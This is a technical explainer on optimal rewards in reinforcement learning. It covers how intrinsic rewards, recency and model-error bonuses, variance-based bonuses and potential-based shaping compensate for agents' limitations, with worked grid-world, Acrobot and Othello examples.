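Both the best rewards and the best objective-only rewards assign small negative numbers to nearly all hungry states. These numbers change how the agent explores, because of the initial values in its table. Part of the gain in these experiments comes from this change and is unrelated to water or boxes.

At birth, every entry in the table is a random number between −0.001 and 0.001. Suppose the objective-only reward is 0 when the animal is hungry, and the highest entry in some state, 0.0009, is for walking into a wall. The animal walks into the wall, stays where it is and receives a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, each collision lowers the entry by only half a percent. If the next-highest entry is 0.0006, the animal has to hit the wall about 80 times before it prefers the other action, unless a random action moves it away first.

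If each hungry step gives a reward of −0.01, the entry for the wall falls to about −0.004 after one collision, which is lower than any untried entry can be. The next time the animal is in that state, it tries another action. It works through all its actions, in one state after another, until it finds food. The untried entries are too high, so each untried action stays attractive until the animal tries it and its entry falls. This is usually called optimistic initialization.

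Adding a constant c to every reward shifts all the true values by c/(1 − γ). With c = −0.01 and γ = 0.99, they fall by 1, so a table that starts at zero is too high by an extra 1, about the worth of one meal. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) proposes this as a general method. It scales the rewards so that the first one the agent finds counts as 1, then subtracts 1 − γ from every reward, which is 0.01 at this discount factor. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains that a positive constant instead makes untried actions look worse than they are, so the agent keeps choosing actions it has already tried.

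The simple objective-only reward has no negative values. It did very poorly with the thirsty animal, and the best reward beat it by a large margin with the boxes. Singh and colleagues suggest that a lack of optimism is the likely reason in both cases, so this comparison alone could make the thirst penalty or the reward for opening boxes look more useful than it is. The general objective-only reward is a fairer comparison because it can penalize hunger, which prompts the same kind of exploration. The best reward beat that one too, by a smaller margin that better measures what valuing the step adds.

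In the fishing experiment, Sorg tuned a constant for his objective-only reward, which provides the same safeguard. For long lives, the best constant made the reward for even a worm slightly negative. This does not change the best policy, but it makes an agent whose table starts at zero less likely to settle for worms.

### A second search with the thirsty animal

Booth and colleagues repeated the reward search for the thirsty animal with 5,196 rewards and a different schedule of 2,000 episodes of 200 steps each. The total of 400,000 steps was more than five times the lifetime Singh and colleagues used. The animal learned by Q-learning, and at the original discount factor of 0.99 the best reward gave −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every other step. This is a general objective-only reward, which penalizes hunger but not thirst.

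That result doesn't contradict the earlier one. An animal with 400,000 steps has more time to learn from meals alone that water is valuable, so it has less need of a reward that favors drinking. The candidate rewards also differed. Booth and colleagues built theirs from 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 and ±1, so the smallest thirst penalty available was 0.05, and Singh and colleagues had found that the useful range was narrow. Luck may also have mattered, since each of the 5,196 rewards had only ten runs. Booth and colleagues did a follow-up with 1,000 runs, but it compared the winner with the top rewards from other settings and not with its closest rivals at 0.99.

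They mainly wanted to know whether a reward that suits one learner also suits another. They ranked all 5,196 rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 and again at 0.8, and the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward gave 0.1 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With this reward, the animal ate about 12,600 meals over its training at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,300 at 0.8.

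They also tried 107 of the participants' rewards on Q-learning and three neural-network methods. For two of the network methods, PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 was the objective-only reward, which gives 1 for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise. The same reward had done very poorly in 2009. The rules about food and thirst had hardly changed, so whether a reward should favor drinking depends heavily on how the animal learns and how long it has to learn.

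## Which limitation calls for which reward

The animals that gained from a reward for drinking or for opening boxes were limited mainly by time. An agent can also do badly because it plans only a few steps ahead, cannot see its food or has a wrong model of its world. Sorg and colleagues searched for a reward to make up for each such weakness separately. Most of the rewards they found encourage the agent to do what it has not done lately, or penalize it for going where its predictions fail, rather than rewarding a step on the way to food.

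### Plans too short to reach the food

A bird lives on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor, open on the left and closed on the right, and a worm lies at the closed end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird always sees where the worm is. The designer measures worms eaten per step over a very long run, so the speed of learning hardly matters.

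This bird needs a planning depth of 8 because the longest trip between worms takes six moves and a bite, and the reward arrives one step later. At that depth it eats a worm about every 6.3 steps. If it plans less deeply, it sometimes wanders at random, like the short-sighted planner in the corridor.

Sorg and colleagues gave the planner a reward with two parts:

r = β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

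Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this state. The second part is a recency bonus, which is 0 for an action the bird took there one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. A planner that cannot reach the worm can still reach some of these bonuses, so it favors moves it has not made recently and searches the corridors methodically. Once the worm comes within range, the reward for eating outweighs the bonuses.

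They searched for the best pair of coefficients separately at each depth from 0 to 9. The best reward brought no gain at depths 0, 8 and 9. The gain was largest at the middle depths, where it sometimes matched the gain from planning at least two steps further ahead. Since the bird has five actions, two more steps multiply the number of possible plans by 25, while the bonus needs only a record of when the bird last did each thing.

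### Food that the agent cannot see

In the next experiment, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead but sees the worm only when standing on it. The bird's model treats what it currently sees as the whole state of the world, so the bird keeps no record of which corridors it has checked.

Singh and colleagues report a very similar experiment with the same two-part reward. They give the total over a lifetime of 10,000 steps, while Sorg and colleagues give the average per step over 200,000 steps.

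| Agent | Worms per step over 200,000 steps | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 0.0060 | 60.5 |
| Objective-only reward | 0.0000086 | 1.1 |
| Best reward | 0.0745 | 408.7 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | not reported |

The agent with the objective-only reward did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random, because of the model it learned. At first it knows of no food, so all actions tie and it wanders until it happens on a worm. Its counts then imply that entering that square sometimes reveals a worm, so it goes back, finds nothing and tries again. After one success and n failures, it estimates the chance of finding a worm there as 1/(n + 1), which never reaches zero, and it knows of no other place to eat. But the new worm is in another corridor and stays there until the agent eats it, so the agent keeps returning to an empty square.

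This also accounts for the two different figures for the objective-only reward. A stuck agent's total barely grows, so its average falls as the run gets longer. The 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps come to 0.00011 per step, while 0.0000086 per step over 200,000 steps comes to 1.7 worms. The random agent eats at a steady rate, so its two figures agree. With the best reward, the agent eats 408.7 worms in 10,000 steps, or about 0.041 per step, but averages 0.0745 per step over 200,000. Neither paper explains the difference. A slow start would fit the numbers, because an agent that ate 409 worms in its first 10,000 steps would need a rate of only about 0.076 afterwards to average 0.0745.

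The best coefficients were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency. Only their ratio affects this planner's choices, so the search fixed their overall size and varied the ratio. An action that the bird last took two steps ago earns a bonus of about 0.49, more than three times the reward for a meal. The bonus must be that large to outweigh the model's false predictions of food at the old square. It makes staying there unattractive, even though the model still makes those predictions.

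The unbounded agent remembers where it has looked. After eating a worm, it checks one of the two remaining corridors and, if that is empty, the other, so it averages 8⅔ steps per worm. The agent with the best reward has no such memory, yet it needs only about 13 steps.

This bird has to keep exploring all its life because the food moves each time it eats, whereas exploration in reinforcement learning usually ends once the agent has learned enough. Random actions would also keep it exploring, but unsystematically, and it would score far lower.

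### Places that the model gets wrong

An agent can see well and plan deeply but still have a model that is wrong in one spot. Sorg and colleagues built two worlds where this happens. In both, the agent predicts its next location from its current location and action, and its moves go wrong a tenth of the time.

In Dark Room, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners, and a dark room in the middle covers two squares that the agent cannot tell apart. With the objective-only reward, the agent keeps entering the room and leaving it on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. In Windy, a large fan at the bottom always blows away from the worm. On the fan's square, 95 percent of the agent's actions fail and the fan pushes it back. The agent's model leaves out the link between the wind and the worm, so the agent tries to force its way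 through the wind, even though walking around would be quicker.

The permitted rewards had three parts: one for eating, one for the model's recent errors in predicting what an action will do, and one for actions the agent has seldom tried.

The error measure has to distinguish errors caused by a wrong model from errors caused by randomness in the world. Suppose a move succeeds nine times in ten and the model predicts that probability correctly. The error is then +0.1 nine times in ten and −0.9 once in ten, which averages zero. The agent therefore keeps a running average of the signed errors and squares the result. In the dark room, the outcome depends on which of the two squares the agent is in, so several visits to the same square produce errors in the same direction and move the average away from zero.

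At the start of the agent's life, its model is inaccurate everywhere, so an agent that only avoided model errors might never learn anything. The bonus for rarely tried actions addresses this. It is proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier tries, so it shrinks permanently, whereas the recency bonus recovers.

In each world, the best reward had a strong penalty for model error and a small bonus for new actions. Sorg and colleagues also tried each world's best reward in the other world, along with a rounded version of the two.

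| Reward | Eating | Model error | Seldom-tried actions | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found in Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found in Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
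| Best agent that avoids the trouble spot | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The Dark Room reward did only about 3 percent worse in Windy than the reward found in Windy, and the Windy reward did no worse in Dark Room than the Dark Room reward. Both depend only on the agent's own record of errors, not on a room or a fan, so they can carry over in a way that a reward for drinking could not.

Sorg and colleagues call this transfer preliminary, and the two worlds are much alike, since each has one bad spot and a safe way around it. If the only path to the worm led through the dark room, a heavy penalty for model error could keep the agent from eating. Even in Dark Room, the last row of the table may understate what is possible, since Sorg expects that an agent that remembered which side it entered from would walk straight through.

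As with thirst and the boxes, the researchers knew which feature was likely to matter and included it in the search. The search showed that model error should have a large weight and determined how large it should be.

### A coarse value function

Sorg and colleagues ran their last experiment on Acrobot, a standard test problem they had not designed. Acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed joint. The agent can apply force only at the joint between the links, and it has to swing the free end up to one link's length above the fixed joint. The designer counts the steps the agent needs to do this 50 times.

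The arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, so the agent cannot keep a table with an entry for every state. It uses Q-learning and divides each angle and speed into k bins, with 48 overlapping sets of divisions. With few bins, the agent learns about many similar states from one experience, but it also has trouble telling apart states that need different actions.

The objective-only reward is −1 per step. The permitted rewards could also depend on h, the height of the tip. This height runs from −1 when the arm hangs straight down to 1 when it points straight up, and the goal is at 0.5. The best reward was about −0.1 + h at every resolution, and it helped at all of them except k = 2, where the value function was too crude to use the height.

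Rewarding height works more like setting a subgoal than rewarding recency or model error does. With a reward of −1 everywhere, the agent can't tell a high swing from a low one until it has reached the goal, whereas a height reward distinguishes them at every step. The gain is unlikely to come from optimistic initial values, since the agent already has those under the objective-only reward, which is negative while its estimates start at zero.

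Changing the reward often helped more than finding a better k for the objective-only reward. The paper's main conjecture compares rewards after the designer has tuned the rest of the agent, so this result comes closer to it than the foraging experiments do, although the tuning here covered only k.

The reward has a flaw for a more capable agent. It is positive whenever h is above 0.1, and the agent does not discount the future, so an agent that could hold the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would collect reward forever and never finish, like the deeper planners in the corridor with the large bonuses.

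### A reward derived from an ideal learner

Researchers chose the form of all these rewards by intuition, then used a search to set the coefficients. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2012) instead derives a reward from the difference between an ideal learner and an approximation of it that needs less computation.

The ideal learner starts with a prior, a probability for each environment it might be in. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and it plans over all its possible future beliefs, so it can calculate the value of new information. Such a plan is usually infeasible to compute because there are too many possible beliefs. A simpler agent averages the environments, weighted by its current beliefs, into a single model and plans with that. It still updates its beliefs as evidence comes in, but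 its plans don't account for future learning.

A planner that saves computation by using the averaged model can fail to explore. For example, an agent might have two levers. The first gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. The second gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns each possibility a probability of one half. In the averaged model the second lever gives 0.5, so the planner never tries it. With a discount factor of 0.99, always pulling the first lever is worth 60 in total. Trying the second lever once and then keeping whichever is better is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 60, or about 80, so the ideal learner tries it.

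The variance-based reward adds a bonus for uncertainty to the cheap planner's reward:

bonus(s, a) = β_R σ_R(s, a) + β_T √(Σ σ_T(s′ | s, a)²)

σ_R is the standard deviation, under the agent's current belief, of the expected reward for action a in state s. σ_T is the same measure for the probability of arriving in s′, and the sum runs over all the states s′. For the unknown lever σ_R is 0.5, so any β_R above 0.2 lifts it past the safe one. After one pull the agent knows the answer and the bonus is gone. A lever that everyone knows to pay 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin gets no bonus at all, because the bonus depends on what the agent doesn't know and not on how random the world is.

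Sorg and colleagues prove a guarantee for an agent of this kind. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, it behaves almost optimally for the true environment at all but a limited number of steps. "Almost optimally" means that its expected discounted total from its current state is within 4ε of the best possible. The number of exceptions is at most of the order of

[Σ C(s, a) / (ε(1 − γ)²)] × ln(1/δ) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))

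where C(s, a) is the number of times the agent must try action a in state s before the bonus there becomes, with high probability, smaller than ε(1 − γ)²/4. The result depends on several conditions:

- The true environment really is a draw from the agent's prior, with finitely many states and actions and expected rewards between 0 and 1.
- The agent solves its averaged model completely, with no limit on planning depth, and makes a new plan only when it has tried some action in some state often enough.
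- Experience with one action in one state never increases the number of tries that another needs.
- The coefficients take the values that the proof prescribes, β_R = 1/√ρ and β_T = γS/((1 − γ)√ρ), where ρ = δ/(2S²A²), S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which a quantity with standard deviation σ lies more than η from its mean with probability at most σ²/η². A bonus that is a large enough multiple of σ therefore covers the error in the averaged model and makes the agent optimistic about anything uncertain. Either the optimism is justified and the agent does well, or the agent tries the uncertain option and learns from it. The bonuses nearly vanish after a limited amount of learning, so the number of bad steps is also limited.

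The theorem prescribes very large coefficients. For a world with five states and two actions, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, β_T is about 31,000, while the reward itself never exceeds 1. Sorg notes that the best coefficients in practice are much smaller, so the guarantee does not cover the agents that did well in the experiments.

It also sets a different standard from the ideal learner's. If the safe lever gave a reward of 0.995, never trying the other lever would be worth 99.5 and trying it about 99.3, so an ideal learner would leave it alone and might miss a lever that gives 1. An agent required to perform close enough to the best policy for the true environment has to try it. Kolter and Ng had earlier proposed a bonus proportional to 1/(n + 1), which brings an agent close to the ideal learner's performance. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), their method is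 faster because it is designed to approach the best Bayesian policy rather than the best policy for the true environment.

The size of the variance bonus depends on what the agent knows beforehand. If its beliefs about different states and actions are independent, the bonus for an action in a given state shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action there. This is much like an older bonus based only on that count. If the agent knows that its world is deterministic, one try of each action in each state is enough to learn its effect.

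Sorg and colleagues tested both situations. In a chain of five states, with unrelated beliefs, an agent with the variance bonus earned 3,465 in 1,000 steps, and agents with bonuses based on 1/√n and 1/n earned 3,462 and 3,430. The standard errors were 20 to 50, so these three results are indistinguishable. An agent that used the averaged model without a bonus earned 3,078.

The other test was Hunt the Wumpus, a computer game set in a dark four-by-four cave. A monster hides in one square, and each square has a 20 percent chance of holding a deadly pit. The agent can smell the monster or feel a draught from a pit only from a neighbouring square, so what it senses in one square changes the odds of danger in others. It has one arrow and one life. Killing the monster scores 1, and every other step before the game ends scores −0.01.

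The variance bonus averaged 0.508 per game over 500 games. The bonuses based on 1/n and 1/√n averaged 0.293 and 0.291, and the averaged model without a bonus scored 0.266. An agent with a large counting bonus spends its time on safe actions it has seldom tried, such as turning in circles, which teach it nothing. The variance bonus doesn't reward turning, because the agent already knows what turning does. One drawback is that the agent sometimes keeps locating pits after it has worked out where the monster is.

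The theorem explains little of the good score in this game. Its guarantee compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state, so even an agent at the bottom of a pit satisfies it, because it can do no better from there.

### Agents that have to work as a team

An agent in a team can also do badly because it doesn't know what its partners will do. In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) extended the optimal reward problem to this case. The team has one objective, but the designer may give each member a different reward. The best set of rewards gives the team the highest expected score.

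In the Food-Shelter world, two agents share a grid with a shelter at the bottom and five corridors at the top. Food appears at the end of one corridor at a time. At each step, an intact shelter breaks with probability 0.3 and stays broken until an agent repairs it. The team gains 1 for each piece of food and loses points while the shelter is broken, so one agent should stay at home while the other forages. The agents cannot communicate. Each plans by simulating possible futures, guessing its partner's moves from the partner's past behavior.

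Each agent's reward was the team's objective plus a bonus for visiting places it had not been to lately. Both agents began with a coefficient of zero on the bonus and adjusted it during their lives. In most runs, one coefficient became positive and the other slightly negative. The agent with the positive coefficient searched the corridors, and the other had a mild reason to stay at the shelter. Both had the same feature available, so the difference in sign came from their roles, not the researchers' choice of features.

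For any amount of computing time per decision, pairs in which each forager learned its own reward scored far higher than pairs with the objective-only reward, and slightly higher than pairs that had to learn a shared reward. When Liu and colleagues added an action for staying put, the foragers with learned rewards mostly ignored it. In one setting they used it 140 times in a life of 5,000 steps, compared with 683 times for foragers with the objective-only reward.

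In a second world, two agents had to corner a prey, and neither had a special role. Both usually learned roughly the same positive coefficient. A single shared reward worked better here than separate ones, probably because it was easier to learn.

The agents in these experiments were short-sighted planners and poor predictors of each other. At the greatest planning depths in Food-Shelter, pairs with the objective-only reward divided the work at least as well as pairs with learned rewards, even though the agents still could not communicate. Short planning therefore seems to have caused much of what looked like a failure to coordinate.

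## Why an optimal reward is neither a shaping hint nor a learned value

An agent may go to water because its reward favors not being thirsty, because its learned value function predicts food after a drink, or because designers added a shaping reward for drinking to guide its early learning. An observer who saw only a few trips could not tell which reason applied. The three cases differ in how long the agent keeps valuing a drink and in which of the agent's limitations that value can make up for.

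### Bonuses that cancel out

Shaping is a term from animal training, where a trainer starts with an easy task and gradually makes it harder. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a designer can add a reward without changing which policy is best. Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper, of the same title, quote an earlier failure by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

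The remedy is to charge the agent for going back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward to each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. The reason is easiest to see by adding up the shaping rewards of three steps, with the usual discounting:

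[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in the middle cancel, so after N steps the sum is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the agent goes on forever and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero. The second depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's total by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and leaves their order unchanged. As Klassen notes, nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

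In one test, Ng and colleagues used a grid on which the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, with no discounting. One potential rose by t/5 with each flag, where t is an estimate of the steps needed to walk straight to the goal, so the agent earns a shaping reward as soon as it takes a flag. But if the potential is zero at the goal, the shaping rewards from start to finish add up to 0.9t by any route, so the agent cannot earn more of them by taking longer.

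Ng and colleagues also showed that no other added reward is safe in every environment, apart from changes such as multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. The thirst penalty is not a difference of potentials, because it applies on every thirsty step and no later reward cancels it. It works on the six-by-six grid, but suppose the food were so far away that an animal going back and forth ate on fewer than about one step in 25 and was still thirsty half the time. With the same reward, it would do better to stay at the water and never eat.

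### The corridor with a potential

In the seven-cell corridor, large bonuses kept the deeper planners from ever eating. Suppose the designer replaces the bonuses with shaping rewards from a potential equal to 0.1 times the cell's number, except at the food in cell 6, where it is 0. A step from cell 4 to cell 5 then earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.095, and the step back loses 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.104. For a planner in cell 5, eating at once is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Stepping back, returning and then eating is worth 0.99² − 0.5, or about 0.48. The detour reduces the value by 0.0199, exactly as much as when only food is rewarded.

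Every planner that looks at least one step ahead now reaches the food in six steps. While the food is out of range, the best plan ends in the furthest cell. Once it is in range, the meal is worth at least 0.95 and no cell's potential is above 0.5. The last column of the table shows the results when the designer gets the direction wrong and uses a potential that falls from 0.6 in cell 0 to 0.1 in cell 5.

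| Planning depth | Food only | Potential rising towards the food | Potential falling towards the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 1 | 31 | 6 | never eats |
| 2 | 22 | 6 | never eats |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | never eats |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The theorem covers both potentials, and with either one a planner that can see the whole corridor takes the shortest route. But the guarantee is about the optimal policy, which a short-sighted planner may not follow. With the falling potential, planners of depths 1 to 3 never eat, although they would find the food by chance if it were the only thing rewarded.

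The designer also has to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Otherwise the term γ^N Φ(s_N) remains, which depends on where the agent finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible finishes. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the worse finish whenever γ is above about 0.1. The potential also has to be zero when a run stops after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent has reached.

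### A head start that later learning removes

A designer can give a tabular Q-learning agent the effect of a potential without adding any reward, by adding the potential to the agent's initial Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a). The other receives no shaping reward and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, each update changes their Q-values by the same amount.

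For example, with the corridor's rising potential, a learning rate of 0.5 and Q₀ = 0, the shaped learner's first step from cell 4 to cell 5 raises its entry for that step from 0 to 0.5 × 0.095 = 0.0475. The other learner's entry starts at 0.4, and its best entry in cell 5 is 0.5, so the same step moves its entry to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.4475, which is also a rise of 0.0475. The two tables still differ by exactly Φ(s) in every state, so every later update matches too.

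Since that difference is the same for all the actions in a state, it doesn't affect which entry is highest or by how much. The usual ways of choosing actions, including taking the highest entry most of the time and acting at random otherwise, depend only on the gaps between a state's entries, so the two learners also behave alike.

Initial values matter less as experience accumulates. Under the conditions for Q-learning to converge, the second learner ends with the true optimal values, whatever its initial values. The shaped learner ends with those values minus Φ(s), which rank the actions in each state in the same order. It keeps receiving shaping rewards, but they no longer affect its behavior.

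Unlike a shaping reward, a primary reward has a lasting effect. Suppose the designer gives the thirsty animal a potential of 0.4 in every state without thirst and 0 in every state with it. A drink then earns 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 immediately, but the animal loses 0.004 on each later step without thirst and 0.4 when thirst returns. The discounted losses also total 0.396, so if the animal never eats, the drink is worth nothing overall. The thirst penalty of 0.04 gives the animal a similar incentive, about 0.37 per drink, but the animal keeps that benefit whether or not it ever eats.

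The best potential is the optimal value function. With it, an agent in the corridor would earn exactly 0 for every step towards the food and lose between 0.01 and 0.02 for every other move, so looking one step ahead would be enough to avoid mistakes. But a designer who already knew this function would have little need for an agent that learns.

Some researchers have had agents learn a potential instead. Sorg describes a system by Konidaris and Barto in which an agent learns values from features that a series of tasks share, then receives those values as a potential in the next task. The values serve as a starting guess that new experience can still correct.

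Wiewiora points out, though, that if the guessed initial values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach its goal for the first time. With optimistic values in a deterministic world, it needs only polynomial time.

### Agents that need more than a hint

A potential can help an agent with a short life if the designer knows enough about the environment to choose it well. In Sorg's fishing world, a potential that marked the route from the worms to the fish would probably have helped more than any reward based on hunger alone. Without that knowledge, the designer may want the agent to settle for something easier, such as eating worms when its life is too short to profit from fishing. No potential can make eating worms the optimal policy if fishing is better in the long run. A potential could favor the worms at first, but the agent's experience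 would gradually undo that bias.

A changing environment raises a similar problem. In the setting where the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, a potential that favored half-open boxes would have encouraged the agent to open them at first. But if its only other reward was for eating, the agent would then have learned that opening a box led to nothing. By step 10,000, when food appeared, it would probably have lost much of its head start. The optimal reward still favored opening boxes then because its effect did not depend on what the agent had learned about food.

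Shaping fails most clearly when the agent's model is wrong. One example is the bird with unlimited foresight that kept going back to an empty square because its model predicted food there. The shaping sum cancels even in a wrong model, so a potential that depends on the bird's square lowers the predicted total of every policy by the same amount. Going back to the empty square is still the best policy under the model, so the bird keeps doing it.

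The recency bonus gets the agent unstuck by changing which policy is best according to its model. The penalty for model error in Dark Room works the same way. Shaping rules out this kind of change. That protects an agent that can find the optimal policy, but it also prevents the designer from helping one that is wrong about which policy is optimal.

### Scoring the last state of a plan

A planner of depth d adds up the rewards of only d steps, so the shaping rewards in each of its plans sum to γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s₀). All the plans start from the same state, so the second term doesn't affect the choice between them. The designer could drop the shaping reward and instead add γ^d Φ(s_d), a score for the last state the planner looks at, to each plan's total.

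Game-playing programs have long used such scores. A chess program cannot look ahead to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is. Programmers call this leaf evaluation because the possible plans form a tree and the program scores the states at the ends of the branches. The corridor's potential helped short-sighted planners in the same way, by scoring the states where their plans ended. The benefit would vanish if the designer set the potential to zero at the end of each plan, as Grześ recommends for the end of an episode.

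Every leaf score therefore has an equivalent reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) report in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that the converse is false for many kinds of agent. The proof in Sorg's thesis uses two two-step plans that share a start state and an end state but pass through different states in between. Neither plan earns any objective reward. Unlike a leaf score, a reward can distinguish the plans, because it can assign a different number to each step.

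This extra freedom isn't always useful. If the planner has a correct model and considers every possible outcome up to depth d, then the optimal value function is a perfect leaf score. It supplies the value of what happens beyond depth d, and no other reward does better. Sorg expected rewards to have an advantage only when the planner also makes errors earlier in the tree, and he studied two planning methods that make such errors.

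Sparse Sampling saves computation by drawing a few possible outcomes of each action instead of considering all of them. Its estimates are noisy, and the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. For example, suppose two actions are both worth 0, but the planner's estimate of each is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. This happens at every level of the tree, so a deeper plan can contain more error.

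UCT plans by simulating a fixed number of complete plans. It chooses each action by its average result so far, plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Early simulations include many bad actions, and their results stay in the averages. A good first move can look bad because the planner followed it with poor moves in early simulations.

### Marble Maze and Othello

Sorg first tested both methods in Marble Maze, a five-by-five grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. The designer counts arrivals at the goal. An agent that falls into a pit returns to the start, and each move has a 20 percent chance of slipping to one side. During their lives, one group of agents adjusted a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, while the other group adjusted only a potential for each state, which is equivalent to a leaf score.

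With Sparse Sampling and two sampled outcomes per action, the agents with general rewards did better at each planning depth and came close to optimal performance. Sorg also gave some agents the true optimal values as leaf scores. These agents did better planning one step ahead than three, because the extra steps added more sampling error than useful foresight. The extra depth did not harm the agents with general rewards in this way.

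For UCT, Sorg removed the slipping so that only the errors from early simulations remained. The agents planned up to 15 steps ahead, with 100 simulated plans for each decision. General rewards again led to nearly optimal behaviour at every depth, while leaf scores helped less at depth 15 than at depth 5. At depth 5, a leaf score that the agent had adjusted to suit its own planning beat the true optimal values, so the best leaf score, like the best reward, depends on the agent.

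In the maze, however, agents with general rewards may have done better partly because those rewards could encode a good route directly. A general reward had a separate number for each action in each state, so it had many more adjustable numbers than a potential.

The Othello experiment is a fairer comparison because both kinds of reward use the same 64 weights, one for each square. A board's score is the total weight of the squares with black pieces minus the total weight of those with white pieces. The potential-based reward gives the black player the change in score from the old board to the new one, while the general reward gives it the new board's full score each time. Under the general reward, a black piece on a valuable square therefore counts again on every later board in a plan, whereas with the potential only the last board counts.

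Black used UCT with 100 simulated plans per move and adjusted its weights over 50,000 games. White used the same method and looked equally far ahead, but was rewarded only for the result of the game. Othello has about 10^28 possible positions, far too many for Sorg to compute the optimal values, so he also tried leaf scores from two other sources. One was the values Black learned during these games, and the other was a million games that a simpler program played against itself.

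| Moves ahead | General reward compared with leaf scores |
|---|---|
| 2 | No better |
| 16 | Better than all of them |
| 32 | No significant difference between the best of each |

Few errors can occur along the way in two moves, so the first result fits the theory. At 16 moves, the general reward had the advantage the theory predicted. In Sorg's test, this player averaged about 0.94 points per game against the white opponent that looked two moves ahead, with a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5. The black player that looked two moves ahead with the leaf score from self-play averaged 0.88 against the same opponent.

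The result at 32 moves is less favorable. Sorg suggests that 100 simulations were too few for such long plans, so that even a general reward could not correct the errors. He expected the advantage to return with more simulations but did not test this. The values that Black learned from its own games gave a good leaf score after about 15,000 games, but Black's results then got worse. Sorg thinks this happened because the method tried to estimate the optimal values instead of choosing the weights by how well the planner played.

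The mathematical result holds because the set of possible rewards includes an equivalent of every leaf score. The evidence that the additional rewards help in practice is more limited. It comes from a small maze, where these rewards had many more adjustable parameters, and from one of three planning depths in Othello.

### Removing the end and watching the means

An observer can test whether an agent drinks because its reward penalizes thirst or because it has learned that drinking leads to meals, without knowing how the agent works. The observer removes the food permanently, leaves the water and the thirst unchanged, and gives the agent time to learn that meals no longer follow. If drinking had only a learned value, the agent loses its preference for it, whereas an agent with a thirst penalty keeps drinking for life. Psychologists used the same reasoning to argue that exploring is not a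 secondary reward.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar test in the opposite order, giving an agent empty boxes. With the best reward, the agent kept opening them before it had ever eaten, so a prediction of food cannot explain why it did.

A potential affects different agents differently. The Q-learner with a potential of 0.4 for being free of thirst loses its preference for drinking, because the shaping rewards cancel over time. A planner of fixed depth never adds up enough steps for them to cancel. Suppose the designer removes the food from the corridor but keeps the rising potential, and cell 6 still ends the episode. A planner of depth 1 then goes back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever, even with a perfect model in which there is no food. Its behaviour would suggest a reward for being near the end of the corridor, although the designer added only a potential that is harmless according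 to the theorem.

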